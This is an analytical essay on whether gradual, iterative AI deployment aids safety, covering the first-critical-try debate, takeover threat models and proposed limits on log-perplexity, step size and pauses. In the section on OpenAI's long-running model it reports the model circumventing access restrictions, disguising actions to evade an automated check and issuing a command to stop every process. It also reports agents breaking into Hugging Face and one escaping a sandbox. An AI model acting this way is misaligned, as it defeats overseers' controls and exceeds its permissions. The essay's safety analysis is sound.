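If the system that matters will be very unlike everything before it, a developer can learn little from how people use the current one. It can only practice by treating a weak system as though it were dangerous. OpenAI says it did this in 2019, when it initially withheld GPT-2 over concerns about malicious use. If AI instead develops gradually, OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", because the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing systems step by step gives society time to adapt.

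Its other example is ChatGPT. People who expected a jump saw the release as bad for safety, and people who expected continuous progress saw it as a chance to learn.

Developers can learn things from a release that they don't learn from tests. Suppose the shop owner's assistant mishandles one payment in 1,000. A test of 200 payments has only an 18% chance of revealing the problem. If 10,000 shops each use the assistant for five payments a day, it will mishandle about 50 on the first day. The developer can then fix the problem, and the fix will probably still work in the next version if that version is only slightly different.

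OpenAI calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" when applied to a new model. It also expects that some future models may be too risky to release in the usual way. It might then restrict them to trusted users, or release only tools that the models have developed.

### GPT-2 and the burden of proof

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, disputes this history. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) describes how OpenAI first gave a few news outlets access to a demo, then released a partial version, and released the full model months later. According to Brundage, OpenAI shared lessons at each step, and none of its caution depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. The GPT-2 release was therefore already iterative deployment.

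The order of the releases supports Brundage's view. If he is right, a staged release lets developers be cautious and still learn from use. They also don't have to decide first whether progress is continuous.

In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz argues that by delaying the release of the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI could test whether it was harmless while it was still able to switch it off. Critics in 2019 wanted OpenAI to publish the model immediately, in a form that anyone could copy. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but nobody knew that beforehand. Mowshowitz also thinks developers can be bolder with models that they run on their own servers, because they can withdraw them if something goes wrong. He supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

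Brundage is more worried that OpenAI's account makes earlier concerns look alarmist, so that people would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they could object to a release. This is somewhat unfair to the whole statement, because OpenAI also writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But the worry is justified if harmfulness rises steeply. On the steep curve in the worked example, one system could have a harmfulness of 1.5% and the next 69%. A developer that waited for overwhelming evidence would get it only from the second system, possibly after releasing it.

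ChatGPT is also a less clear example than OpenAI suggests. Mowshowitz argues that its main effects were a huge increase in AI use and spending, and more money and attention for OpenAI. These effects have little to do with whether progress is continuous. A release can therefore teach developers how to make the next system safer but also make it arrive sooner, which leaves them less time to apply the lesson.

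### Continuous change can still be too fast

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, published a reply by one of its staff, who was not speaking for the whole institute. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* objects that, as Matthew Barnett had pointed out in 2019, "continuous" doesn't mean slow. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the world of the 1500s, and it expects this transformation to begin within a few years. Being able to predict such an upheaval wouldn't make it safe. (The reply takes OpenAI to mean that centuries of change will fit into a few years, but OpenAI gave a date only for the start.)

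This objection is correct, because iterative deployment needs small steps and time between them, and continuity guarantees neither. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that the method works best when a developer releases models very often, with minor changes between them. He noted that some of OpenAI's systems could differ significantly from its earlier releases. The first reasoning models, for example, came from a new kind of training, and GPT-4o's behavior in conversation may have given OpenAI little help in predicting how a model would reason before answering.

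Releases also give society only a limited chance to adapt, because companies use many models internally before releasing them and never release some of them. In the hypothetical history of six systems, the developer could have learned something from each of C, D and E, but the public had no chance to adapt to them because it never saw them.

### Intermediate systems as second chances and as helpers

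In *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit gives two reasons why intermediate systems help. First, developers probably get more than one attempt at alignment. If they get it wrong in a system that is bad at deception, they can see the mistake, survive it and try something else. Second, people could align a system about as capable as themselves and then use it to help keep its successors aligned.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) takes a similar approach to early AGI. It compares alignment to a child's first game of bowling, in which the ball will almost certainly end up in the gutter without bumpers. It proposes that developers give top priority to safeguards that let them correct course if they find they have built or deployed a misaligned model. The plan works only if the first misaligned model is not yet capable enough to evade those safeguards.

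*More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. Collier replies that we will get more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. In Collier's view, the book's argument needs a radical discontinuity that Yudkowsky and Soares never justify. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but it has spent plenty of time there.

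In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, Barak agrees that there will be more than one chance. He also expects people to have AI systems that help with defence and research, so society will become more capable along with the systems it has to control. If AI ends in disaster, he expects that people will have had many chances to prevent it and failed each time.

Using one system to align the next has its own risk, because every handover could go wrong. Smaller steps make each handover easier, but they also mean more handovers. Suppose developers have to cover four orders of magnitude of effective compute. With steps of one order of magnitude, each handover has a 4% chance of introducing a serious fault that nobody notices. The table shows what could happen if the developers halve the step size. (The numbers are invented.)

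| Step size (orders of magnitude) | Effect of halving the step | Handovers | Risk per handover | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4 | 4% | 15% |
| 0.5 | Cuts the risk per handover to a quarter | 8 | 1% | 8% |
| 0.5 | Cuts it to half | 8 | 2% | 15% |
| 0.5 | Doesn't change it | 8 | 4% | 28% |

Smaller steps make the whole chain safer only if the risk per handover falls faster than the step size. That is plausible if the main danger is that the supervising system is much weaker than the one it supervises. It is less plausible if every new training run has its own chance of going wrong, for example because some tasks accidentally reward cheating. In that case, developers would do better to improve how well they detect faults than to take more steps.

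Kulveit doesn't think continuity solves alignment. Even if people aligned individual human-level systems almost perfectly, they might end up powerless in a world they no longer understood.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky replied to Barak in the comments on his post that people can observe their failures and learn from them only up to a certain point, after which "failure kills the observer". Even if the transition is continuous, he argued, people still have to apply what they learned before that point to the systems that come after it.

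Yudkowsky had already used the phrase "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he compared alignment research with the early decades of neural networks. Researchers then used a complicated, fragile component for years before they found a very simple one that worked much better. Yudkowsky expects people to have only the fragile kind of method when they first need alignment to work. He doesn't claim that any of the problems would be impossible to solve given 100 years.

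Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, makes the idea of a first critical try more precise by tying it to the first time AI systems have a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability to kill or disempower everyone if they try. Until then, any attempt to take over would fail, so people are safe from takeover even if the systems want it. After that, safety depends on what the systems choose to do. Even if capability rose in tiny increments, there would still be a first system, or group of systems, whose attempt would succeed.

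Having to make a critical try doesn't mean that people will fail. As Carlsmith points out, anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making one, because the water might contain a deadly poison, but poison is so unlikely that this isn't worrying. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after learning enough from less dangerous work. The worry about AI is that nothing people can safely practise on will be similar enough to the real case.

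Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI systems could have such an advantage.

| Who could take over | Can people prevent this situation? |
|---|---|
| One AI system acting alone | Plausibly, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each system |
| Several AI systems acting together | Harder, because people will probably need AI systems to restrain one another |
| Several AI systems that all seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because stopping them from communicating isn't enough |
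| Several AI systems that all seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

AI systems might seek power at about the same time without agreeing to. A war or natural disaster could make all their attempts more likely to succeed, or one system's visible attempt could prompt the others to join in.

Small steps help most against a single system acting alone because, as Matthew Barnett argued, it couldn't easily overpower all the other AI systems. But if people rely on those other systems for protection, the systems might be able to take over together. More time between systems helps most against separate escapes. If a second system escapes human control six months after the first, people may have dealt with the first by then. They probably won't have if the second escapes within days.

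Collier is therefore right that continuity gives people more chances to practise, but wrong that it removes the first critical try. Some critics would rather call it the last try, since people will have aligned many weaker systems beforehand. That description is fair, but it doesn't make a fatal mistake any easier to correct.

### Useful lessons and sufficient lessons

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) responds to people who think that experience with weaker systems solves the problem. He grants that people learn from earlier attempts but argues, with examples from engineering and war, that they may not learn enough.

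- NASA lost contact with the Mars Observer probe in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve and built up during an 11-month flight in zero gravity. NASA had experience with earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth fully reproduced those conditions.
- France spent years before the Second World War fortifying its borders, using what it had learned in the first. It expected a German advance through the Ardennes forest to take at least three days, which would leave enough time to bring up troops. Germany got through fast enough to win. The invasion was continuous, with one battalion after another crossing the border, but France couldn't rebuild its defences between battalions.
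- In 1982, engineers sent the Viking 1 lander on Mars a software update to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections.

The Viking example is especially relevant to iterative deployment, which depends on developers being able to pause or withdraw a system. If a failure damages their ability to correct the system, they may not get another attempt.

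Yudkowsky also argues that testing AI systems while they are too weak to be dangerous means testing them under different conditions from those in which they could do harm. You can't find out whether someone is trustworthy with a billion dollars by lending them ten, because a clever thief would return the ten. Likewise, the shop owner's assistant might be honest with a $200 card but then steal the $50,000 once it had the password, even if its capabilities and aims hadn't changed.

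These analogies show only that experience can be insufficient. Germany also had only one try at its attack through the Ardennes, and succeeded. An AI system attempting a takeover may have only one try too. To judge how likely people are to fail, we need to know how much of what they learn from one system will carry over to the next.

Suppose an advanced AI system could go wrong in 100 independent ways, each with a 5% chance of causing disaster. If developers learn nothing from weaker systems, the chance of disaster is 99.4%. If they find and fix 90 of the faults in weaker systems, and the other ten appear only once a system is able to take over, the chance falls to 40%. If they fix 99, it falls to 5%. In this example, learning from earlier systems greatly reduces the risk, but fixing 90% of the faults isn't enough to make the system safe.

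One commenter on the essay, who had criticized Yudkowsky before, similarly argues that every level of capability carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparing with weaker systems can change that chance substantially. How much it helps depends on how long people have those systems, how well they use the time, and how similar the systems are to their successors. The commenter thinks Yudkowsky has not explained why this preparation would achieve so little.

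The main disagreement is about the last step before AI systems can take over. Barak regards it as one more step in a long series, in which researchers apply what they learned from earlier problems to the next one. He doesn't believe that an alignment technique will work one day and fail completely after a 16-hour training run. Max Harms argues in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that this learning helps only if what people do to align AI systems on Monday is still relevant on Tuesday. Weaker systems let people practise on related goals that are probably easier, but that doesn't give them more attempts at the real one. A weak system may never scheme against people, because scheming wouldn't gain it anything. The first dangerous system could therefore also be the first to put much effort into scheming.

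Harms thinks it is hard to say whether the first dangerous system will be much like current ones. Barak's position is stronger for faults unrelated to takeover, such as forgetting instructions during a long task, because these should show up in weaker systems too. It is weaker for aims that a system has reason to act on only when a takeover would succeed, because the system's incentives change at that point, and smaller steps in capability don't make that change any smaller.

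### Whether help arrives before danger

The plan to use intermediate systems as helpers needs something like Carlsmith's "sweet spot". Gradual progress doesn't guarantee that useful abilities will arrive before dangerous ones. Suppose AI systems become able to solve the hardest alignment problems at 100 units of effective compute and able to take over at 400. Developers can then stop in between and use the systems they have. If the numbers are reversed, developers reach the dangerous level first, however small their steps are. Smaller steps then help only if developers recognise the danger and stop.

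MIRI replies that nobody knows where these thresholds are, how far apart they are, or whether they are meaningfully different, so it thinks a company should have to show that its plan is safe before continuing. OpenAI's examples of AI systems that already help include models that write critiques to help people notice flaws, and GPT-4, which has been used to moderate content. But the critique research dates from 2022, and in 2023 OpenAI announced that its current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI still believes that greater intelligence can help align superintelligence, but calls this "not yet proven".

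AI systems become useful gradually, which somewhat weakens MIRI's objection. They can help write tests, monitor other systems and repair vulnerable software long before they can solve alignment. Such help may also raise the level of capability at which a system becomes dangerous. In the discussion of *Continuity Assumptions*, Kulveit suggests trying to preserve today's situation, in which no single AI can kill everyone, as AI systems become more capable.

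One participant doubted that this would work against every kind of attack. Defence may be harder than offence for some of them. Defenders, unlike an out-of-control AI system, also have to obey laws and prepare for threats that others consider hypothetical. They may not trust their own AI systems enough to use them fully, either. For example, armed forces would be unlikely to give an AI system complete access to the computers that control nuclear weapons, even if it needed that access to protect those computers.

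The arguments therefore rely on different premises, and not all of them depend on whether change is smooth.

| Claim | Does it need smooth change? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing one system helps developers make the next one safer | Yes, with steps small enough for the systems to be similar | Failures that people notice, survive and correct in time |
| Intermediate systems can help align their successors | Yes, or at least a system in the useful range | Useful abilities that arrive before dangerous ones, and help that people can check |
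| There will be a first critical try | No | AI systems that could one day take over, with no chance of recovery if they did |
| People will probably fail it | No, though a jump would make failure more likely | Important faults that weaker systems don't reveal |

### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the fullest public example of iterative deployment. OpenAI had built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods. In May, it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. When OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, the model behaved in ways that tests before deployment had not revealed.

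In one case, OpenAI was testing the model on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement and had been instructed to share its results only on the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's rules called for participants to post them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a way around the restrictions on outside access, found one and posted its work. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task.

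In another case, the model tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately. When an automated check blocked it, the model disguised its actions so that the check would not recognise them. Each action could look acceptable on its own, so safeguards that examine one action at a time were inadequate.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that checks the whole task and can pause the work and alert the user, and gave users better ways to inspect what the model was doing.

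OpenAI then reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and in the several weeks that followed, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

This case supports the argument for iterative deployment. The failures were survivable, people noticed them, and OpenAI used them to improve the same model. It found that improving the model's results on the new tests also made its behaviour safer in actual use. But OpenAI learned this without releasing the model to the public, so the case is better evidence for expanding access in small steps than for early public release. It is closer to Brundage's account of GPT-2 than to the contrast OpenAI drew in 2025.

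It also shows how much can happen in a model's internal use before the public learns of it. The public knew in May that the model existed and was good at mathematics. By the time OpenAI described the failures, the company had already paused the model, changed it and resumed using it.

The case is less reassuring about a first critical try. The model openly explained, in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the automated check. As Harms would expect, OpenAI was practising on an easier problem than it would face with a system that concealed its intentions. Such a system would have been harder to catch, and its failures would have been harder to turn into tests.

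OpenAI also could not fully undo the leak. It quickly closed the public post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited the model's work. This leak was harmless and even useful, but a leak of something dangerous would have been just as hard to reverse.

The results after the restart are encouraging but limited. The reruns covered situations OpenAI already knew about, and because the model's behaviour is partly random, it may not have attempted the same unwanted action in every rerun. In one of the low-severity cases, the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on the machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the lack of damage was partly luck.

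A few weeks without a serious failure also can't rule out rare ones. Suppose staff had run 1,000 long sessions after the restart without one. They could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 3 in 1,000. If the company then expanded use to 100,000 sessions, there could still be up to about 300 serious failures.

OpenAI also didn't apply what it had learned to all its systems in time. While the long-running model was back in use under its new monitor, other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during evaluations that had no such monitoring.

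## Can developers keep the steps small?

Developers choose how large to make each training run, when to stop it and when to start the next one, so they partly control the step size. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist warned in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that if AI development continues on its current path, the systems of the next few years are likely to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" and to do more and more of their own development. By "jumps," Pachocki seems to mean large advances rather than breaks in a trend, because Pachocki attributes progress mainly to growing computing power and treats new algorithms as discoveries along the way. But even an advance that follows the trend can be too large for people to handle.

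Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He thought no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

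Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it. OpenAI has since said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

The pause shows that a developer can interrupt its own series of systems. But OpenAI was reacting to an incident, and delaying a training run by two months doesn't in itself make the next step smaller.

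### Common limits on log-perplexity

In November, Pachocki proposed a more systematic approach. As Kaplan summarises it, developers would adopt "common limits" based on log-perplexity and other measurements. Each developer would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The distance between limits would set the size of each step.

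Log-perplexity falls gradually during pretraining, so a developer can watch it and stop at a chosen value. Kaplan doubts that log-perplexity is a good basis for limits, but calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

A limit on log-perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount of computing. Log-perplexity would at least reflect better algorithms, provided that they improve pretraining. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), this includes models that advanced the frontier. A cap of 10^26 operations would therefore have permitted much of the year's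 progress.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the values that Pachocki associates with particular advances. The last column converts each one into the probability that a model typically gives to the next piece of code.

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
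| about 0.76 | A model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| 0.70 to 0.68 | Further transformative capabilities, expected but not yet seen | 50% to 51% |

The range from 0.70 to 0.68 is an obvious place for a limit, but nobody can say which capabilities to expect there. Yudkowsky responded to the published curve by pointing out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values. That is a serious problem for placing limits just before dangerous abilities appear, but less of a problem for keeping the steps small, because small steps are most useful when people don't know what is coming.

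Whether a given step is small depends on how quickly harmfulness rises. In the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, each tenfold increase in compute cut the prediction error by about 11%. If the same held for OpenAI's test, going from 0.76 to 0.74 would take about 1.7 times as much effective compute. On the gentle curve in the worked example, a step of that size could raise harmfulness by at most 0.06, but on the steep curve it could raise it by 0.52. (The conversion is rough, since the 2020 study used different models and data.)

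### Two principles without numbers

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits should loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

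They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But as Constantin notes, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to any that didn't. They left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes the first principle, since a limit that can move and has no starting value doesn't rule out any particular step. The second principle is more substantive because it requires the developer to show that a step is safe. Brundage had worried that critics of a release would instead have to prove that it was dangerous.

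Altman and Brockman say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI may already be close to such a threshold. It relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and its evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less reliable.

Pachocki gives three reasons why monitoring a model's reasoning could become less useful. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining makes them smarter even when they don't write down any reasoning, so there is less for a monitor to read. This last reason is a good argument for limiting log-perplexity in particular, since log-perplexity measures the kind of progress that makes this monitoring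 less useful.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve, said he was eager to work on shared measures, and listed three drawbacks of using log-perplexity as a limit.

The first problem is that log-perplexity doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same log-perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its log-perplexity was only about 0.002 lower. Under a rule that allowed steps of 0.02 in log-perplexity, that gain would have counted as a tenth of one step.

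If Ivanov's estimate for openly available models also holds for closed ones, a cap on log-perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would probably put more effort into everything else.

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers can change the score without changing what the finished model can do. A cap would give them a reason to make the score worse. For example, a developer whose model is about to fall below 0.70 on a test of code could leave some code out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. The score would stay above the limit, and the finished model might be just as good at programming.

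The third is that a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous than pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make cheating spread, as it did in Anthropic's experiment. A developer could therefore keep to the limit and still end up with a model that is at least as capable and more inclined to misbehave.

Pachocki's point about monitoring, however, favors a limit on log-perplexity. A model that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning often uses them by reasoning in writing that people can read, whereas a model with better pretraining can do more without writing anything down. A limit might therefore make harmful tendencies more common but also easier to notice, and nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

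Kaplan's objections are convincing against a limit on log-perplexity alone, but Pachocki also proposed limits based on "other measurements". Anthropic would combine measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. If developers also had to limit overall capability, they would gain much less by moving effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The two companies' positions are therefore closer than they appear in the exchange, and differ mainly on how much weight to give log-perplexity.

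Using both kinds of measure also makes sense because they have different weaknesses. A developer could treat a step as too large if either measure changed by more than the agreed amount.

### Comparing one company with another

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that scores depend on the training data, the training method and the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. If one company's tokenizer produces longer tokens than another's, each token is harder to predict, so the first company's model gets a worse average score even if it predicts the whole text equally well. A common limit of 0.70 might then be stricter for one company than for another.

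This could even distort a single company's record. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published scores may not correct for the change.

Mowshowitz thinks companies' scores needn't be comparable with each other at first, because the most important thing is how each company's models change relative to one another. He is right about step size, because a rule that no model may score more than 0.02 below its predecessor requires comparable scores only within each company, while a rule that no model may score below 0.70 requires them across the industry. Step limits would therefore be easier to introduce, although a step of 0.02 might still represent different amounts of progress at different companies.

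### Small steps can still be fast

A limit on step size doesn't limit speed. Suppose a developer agrees that each new model will lower log-perplexity by at most 0.02. At the two rates that Cotra and Denain fitted to OpenAI's scores, such a step takes

0.02 / 0.022 per year = 0.91 years, or about 11 months

0.02 / 0.156 per year = 0.13 years, or about 7 weeks

The developer follows the rule in both cases, but at the faster rate it takes almost eight steps a year instead of about one. That is too many for evaluators who need three months to study each model.

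Pachocki expects transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, a range that is also 0.02 wide. OpenAI would take 11 months to cross it at the old rate and about 7 weeks at the recent rate. It could cross the whole range in a single permitted step, without building any model in between.

(The faster rate may be wrong. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, and OpenAI admits that it had only a small amount of test data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration.)

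To limit speed as well, developers would need a minimum time between steps. The fastest permitted pace is then the largest permitted step divided by the shortest permitted interval. Steps of 0.02 at least three months apart allow up to 0.08 a year, which is about half the recent rate but nearly four times the old one. To return to the old rate, developers would have to wait 11 months between steps.

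| Rule | Hypothetical example | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on the level | No model below 0.70 until monitoring improves | Go from 0.78 to 0.70 in one step |
| A limit on step size | Each model at most 0.02 below the last | Take a step every few weeks |
| A minimum interval | At least three months between models | Make each step much larger |

None of these rules covers access. A developer could follow all three and still let a model run for ten times as long, or connect 1,000 copies of it to the internet. If those changes count as development steps, they need their own limits.

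### Amodei's speed limit

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development in an essay of 30 November (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Amodei's main concern was that AI models might soon be able to build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement.

Anthropic adopted two delays of its own. It postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei said this was a precaution rather than a response to a particular incident. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

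The 14-day wait applies directly to the feedback loop in which AI improves AI, but its effect depends on how fast the loop already runs. In the earlier model with b = 1.2, each doubling of research speed takes 60% as long as the one before it. The table adds a 14-day wait to each doubling, assuming every doubling requires one new AI model.

| Doubling | Time without the wait | Time with the wait | Increase |
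|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12.5 months | 4% |
| Fourth | 79 days | 93 days | 18% |
| Seventh | 17 days | 31 days | 82% |
| Tenth | 4 days | 18 days | 380% |

The wait makes almost no difference at first, but a large one once the loop is very fast. It also prevents infinitely many doublings in 30 months. But it would still allow up to 26 doublings a year, a roughly 67-million-fold increase, so it could only be part of a speed limit.

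A fixed wait after each model could also encourage larger steps. A developer that wants to lower log-perplexity by 0.08 waits 56 days if it takes four steps, but only 14 if it takes one. A 14-day wait is probably too short for this to matter much, but a three-month wait would give developers a considerable incentive to take larger steps, and they would need a limit on step size too. A wait that lengthened with the size of the step would remove the incentive.

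### The overhang objection

The main argument against holding back is that it could make a later step larger. While developers wait, factories keep producing chips and researchers keep having ideas. When the wait ends, developers can use all the new chips and ideas at once. The difference between what developers could build and what they have built is called an overhang.

Suppose effective compute would normally grow tenfold a year, and developers pause for a year. The size of the overhang depends on how much of the normal growth in chips and ideas continues during the pause. For the table, suppose also that developers use the whole overhang in a single step as soon as the pause ends, and that normal growth then resumes.

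| Share of normal growth that continues | Size of the next step | Lasting delay | Largest change on the gentle curve | Largest change on the steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | × 10 | none | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 50% | × 3.2 | 6 months | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| 10% | × 1.26 | 11 months | 0.02 | 0.24 |

The objection to a pause is strongest if growth continues at its usual rate while developers pause. A year's pause then doesn't delay development in the long run, and developers take one tenfold step instead of two ordinary steps of about threefold each. If growth continues at only half that rate, the next step is no larger than usual, and the pause delays development by six months.

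It is not clear which row is closest to reality. Chip makers would probably build fewer factories if their largest customers stopped expanding. A developer that stopped running large experiments might also have fewer good ideas to save up. Pachocki observes that meaningful progress in algorithms tends to go together with access to computing power.

But AI systems can keep working on ideas while nobody is training a larger model. OpenAI says its agents now do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). If the agents spent a pause designing better training methods, the overhang could be large. A pause that also restricted this research would avoid much of the problem, but it would be harder to enforce.

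Short pauses cause little trouble. If everything else continued at the normal rate, effective compute would grow only about 1.3-fold during Anthropic's six-week delay. Adding that growth to an ordinary half-factor step would raise the largest possible change on the steep curve from 0.85 to 0.91.

The best reply to the objection is that developers don't have to use the whole overhang all at once. After a year's pause, a developer might be able to train a model with ten times as much effective compute as its last one. It could first train a model with only twice as much, test it, and then continue.

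This reply is right, but it depends on developers' restraint. Before the pause, a developer might have had to wait six months for the chips it needed for its next step. After the pause, it already has the chips, and only a rule or its own caution makes it wait between steps. Anyone who wants a long pause should therefore decide before it begins how developers will resume, including how large the first step will be and how long they will wait before the second.

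### Overhangs under a log-perplexity limit

A limit on log-perplexity could create a different kind of overhang, because it would hold back one part of progress while the others continued. Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, each 8 points more capable than the last, with 4 points from better pretraining and 4 from better reinforcement learning. The developer then reaches a limit that holds log-perplexity constant for a year, but its researchers keep finding better pretraining methods.

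| Release | Gain without the limit | Gain with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 8 | 4 |
| After 12 months | 8 | 4 |
| After 18 months, with the limit lifted | 8 | 16 |

By the third release, the developer has gained 24 points either way. The limit has halved the first two steps and doubled the third. (The example assumes that the two kinds of progress simply add up, which may be wrong. Better pretraining might make reinforcement learning more effective, and the third step would then be larger still.)

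Something similar may have happened at OpenAI by accident. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of the company's progress in that time therefore came from other kinds of training. Log-perplexity then fell quickly. If gw is right that OpenAI was working through a backlog of pretraining research, the acceleration of 2026 shows how much unused research can accumulate while one kind of training stalls.

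A developer could avoid this problem by lowering the limit in small stages. In the example, it could allow 8 points per release after the year ended, as before. It would then have to leave some of the available improvement unused until the stages ended, while its researchers said a much better model was ready to train.

### Does an early start make for a slower takeoff?

Some people take the overhang argument further and conclude that developers should build advanced AI early. Developers who build each system as soon as the hardware permits have to wait for new chips, power supplies and data centres before they can build a much larger one, which keeps the steps small. If they start later, hardware will be plentiful, and far more powerful systems could follow the first capable one almost immediately.

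Suppose the amount of hardware that one developer can afford triples every year. If everybody waited five years, the developer could then use 243 times as much, which is nearly five steps of half an order of magnitude taken at once. If it had started right away, the same increase would have been spread over five years, with time to study the systems in between.

The argument assumes that hardware would become available at the same rate whether or not anybody was building advanced AI. This is doubtful because the success of ChatGPT brought far more money into the industry, and much of that money paid for chips. An early start therefore uses up some of the overhang but also makes the supply of hardware grow faster. Which effect is larger depends on how much of the demand for advanced chips comes from AI, and today a great deal of it does.

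Hardware may also limit the pace of progress less than it used to. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that many of the models that advanced the frontier in 2026 didn't need record amounts of computing power. Developers don't have to wait for new chips before the next step if they already have much more hardware than they use for a single training run, or if AI systems find better algorithms faster than factories can build chips.

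The case for an early start is also mainly about when to begin, and developers have already begun. Someone can accept that building weaker systems early was good and still want a pause before the first very dangerous one. By then, the weaker systems might be able to help with safety research, as in Carlsmith's "sweet spot".

Pachocki's essay contains another reason to time a pause carefully. Some of the most useful safety methods came from the same research that made models more capable. For example, developers could monitor written reasoning only after they had built models that reason in writing. If they had stopped before then, safety researchers would have had more time but no written reasoning to study. This favours pausing when people already know which problems they need to work on. The September essay lists several such problems, including training monitors that look directly at a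 model's internal activity.

### Competitors and outside checks

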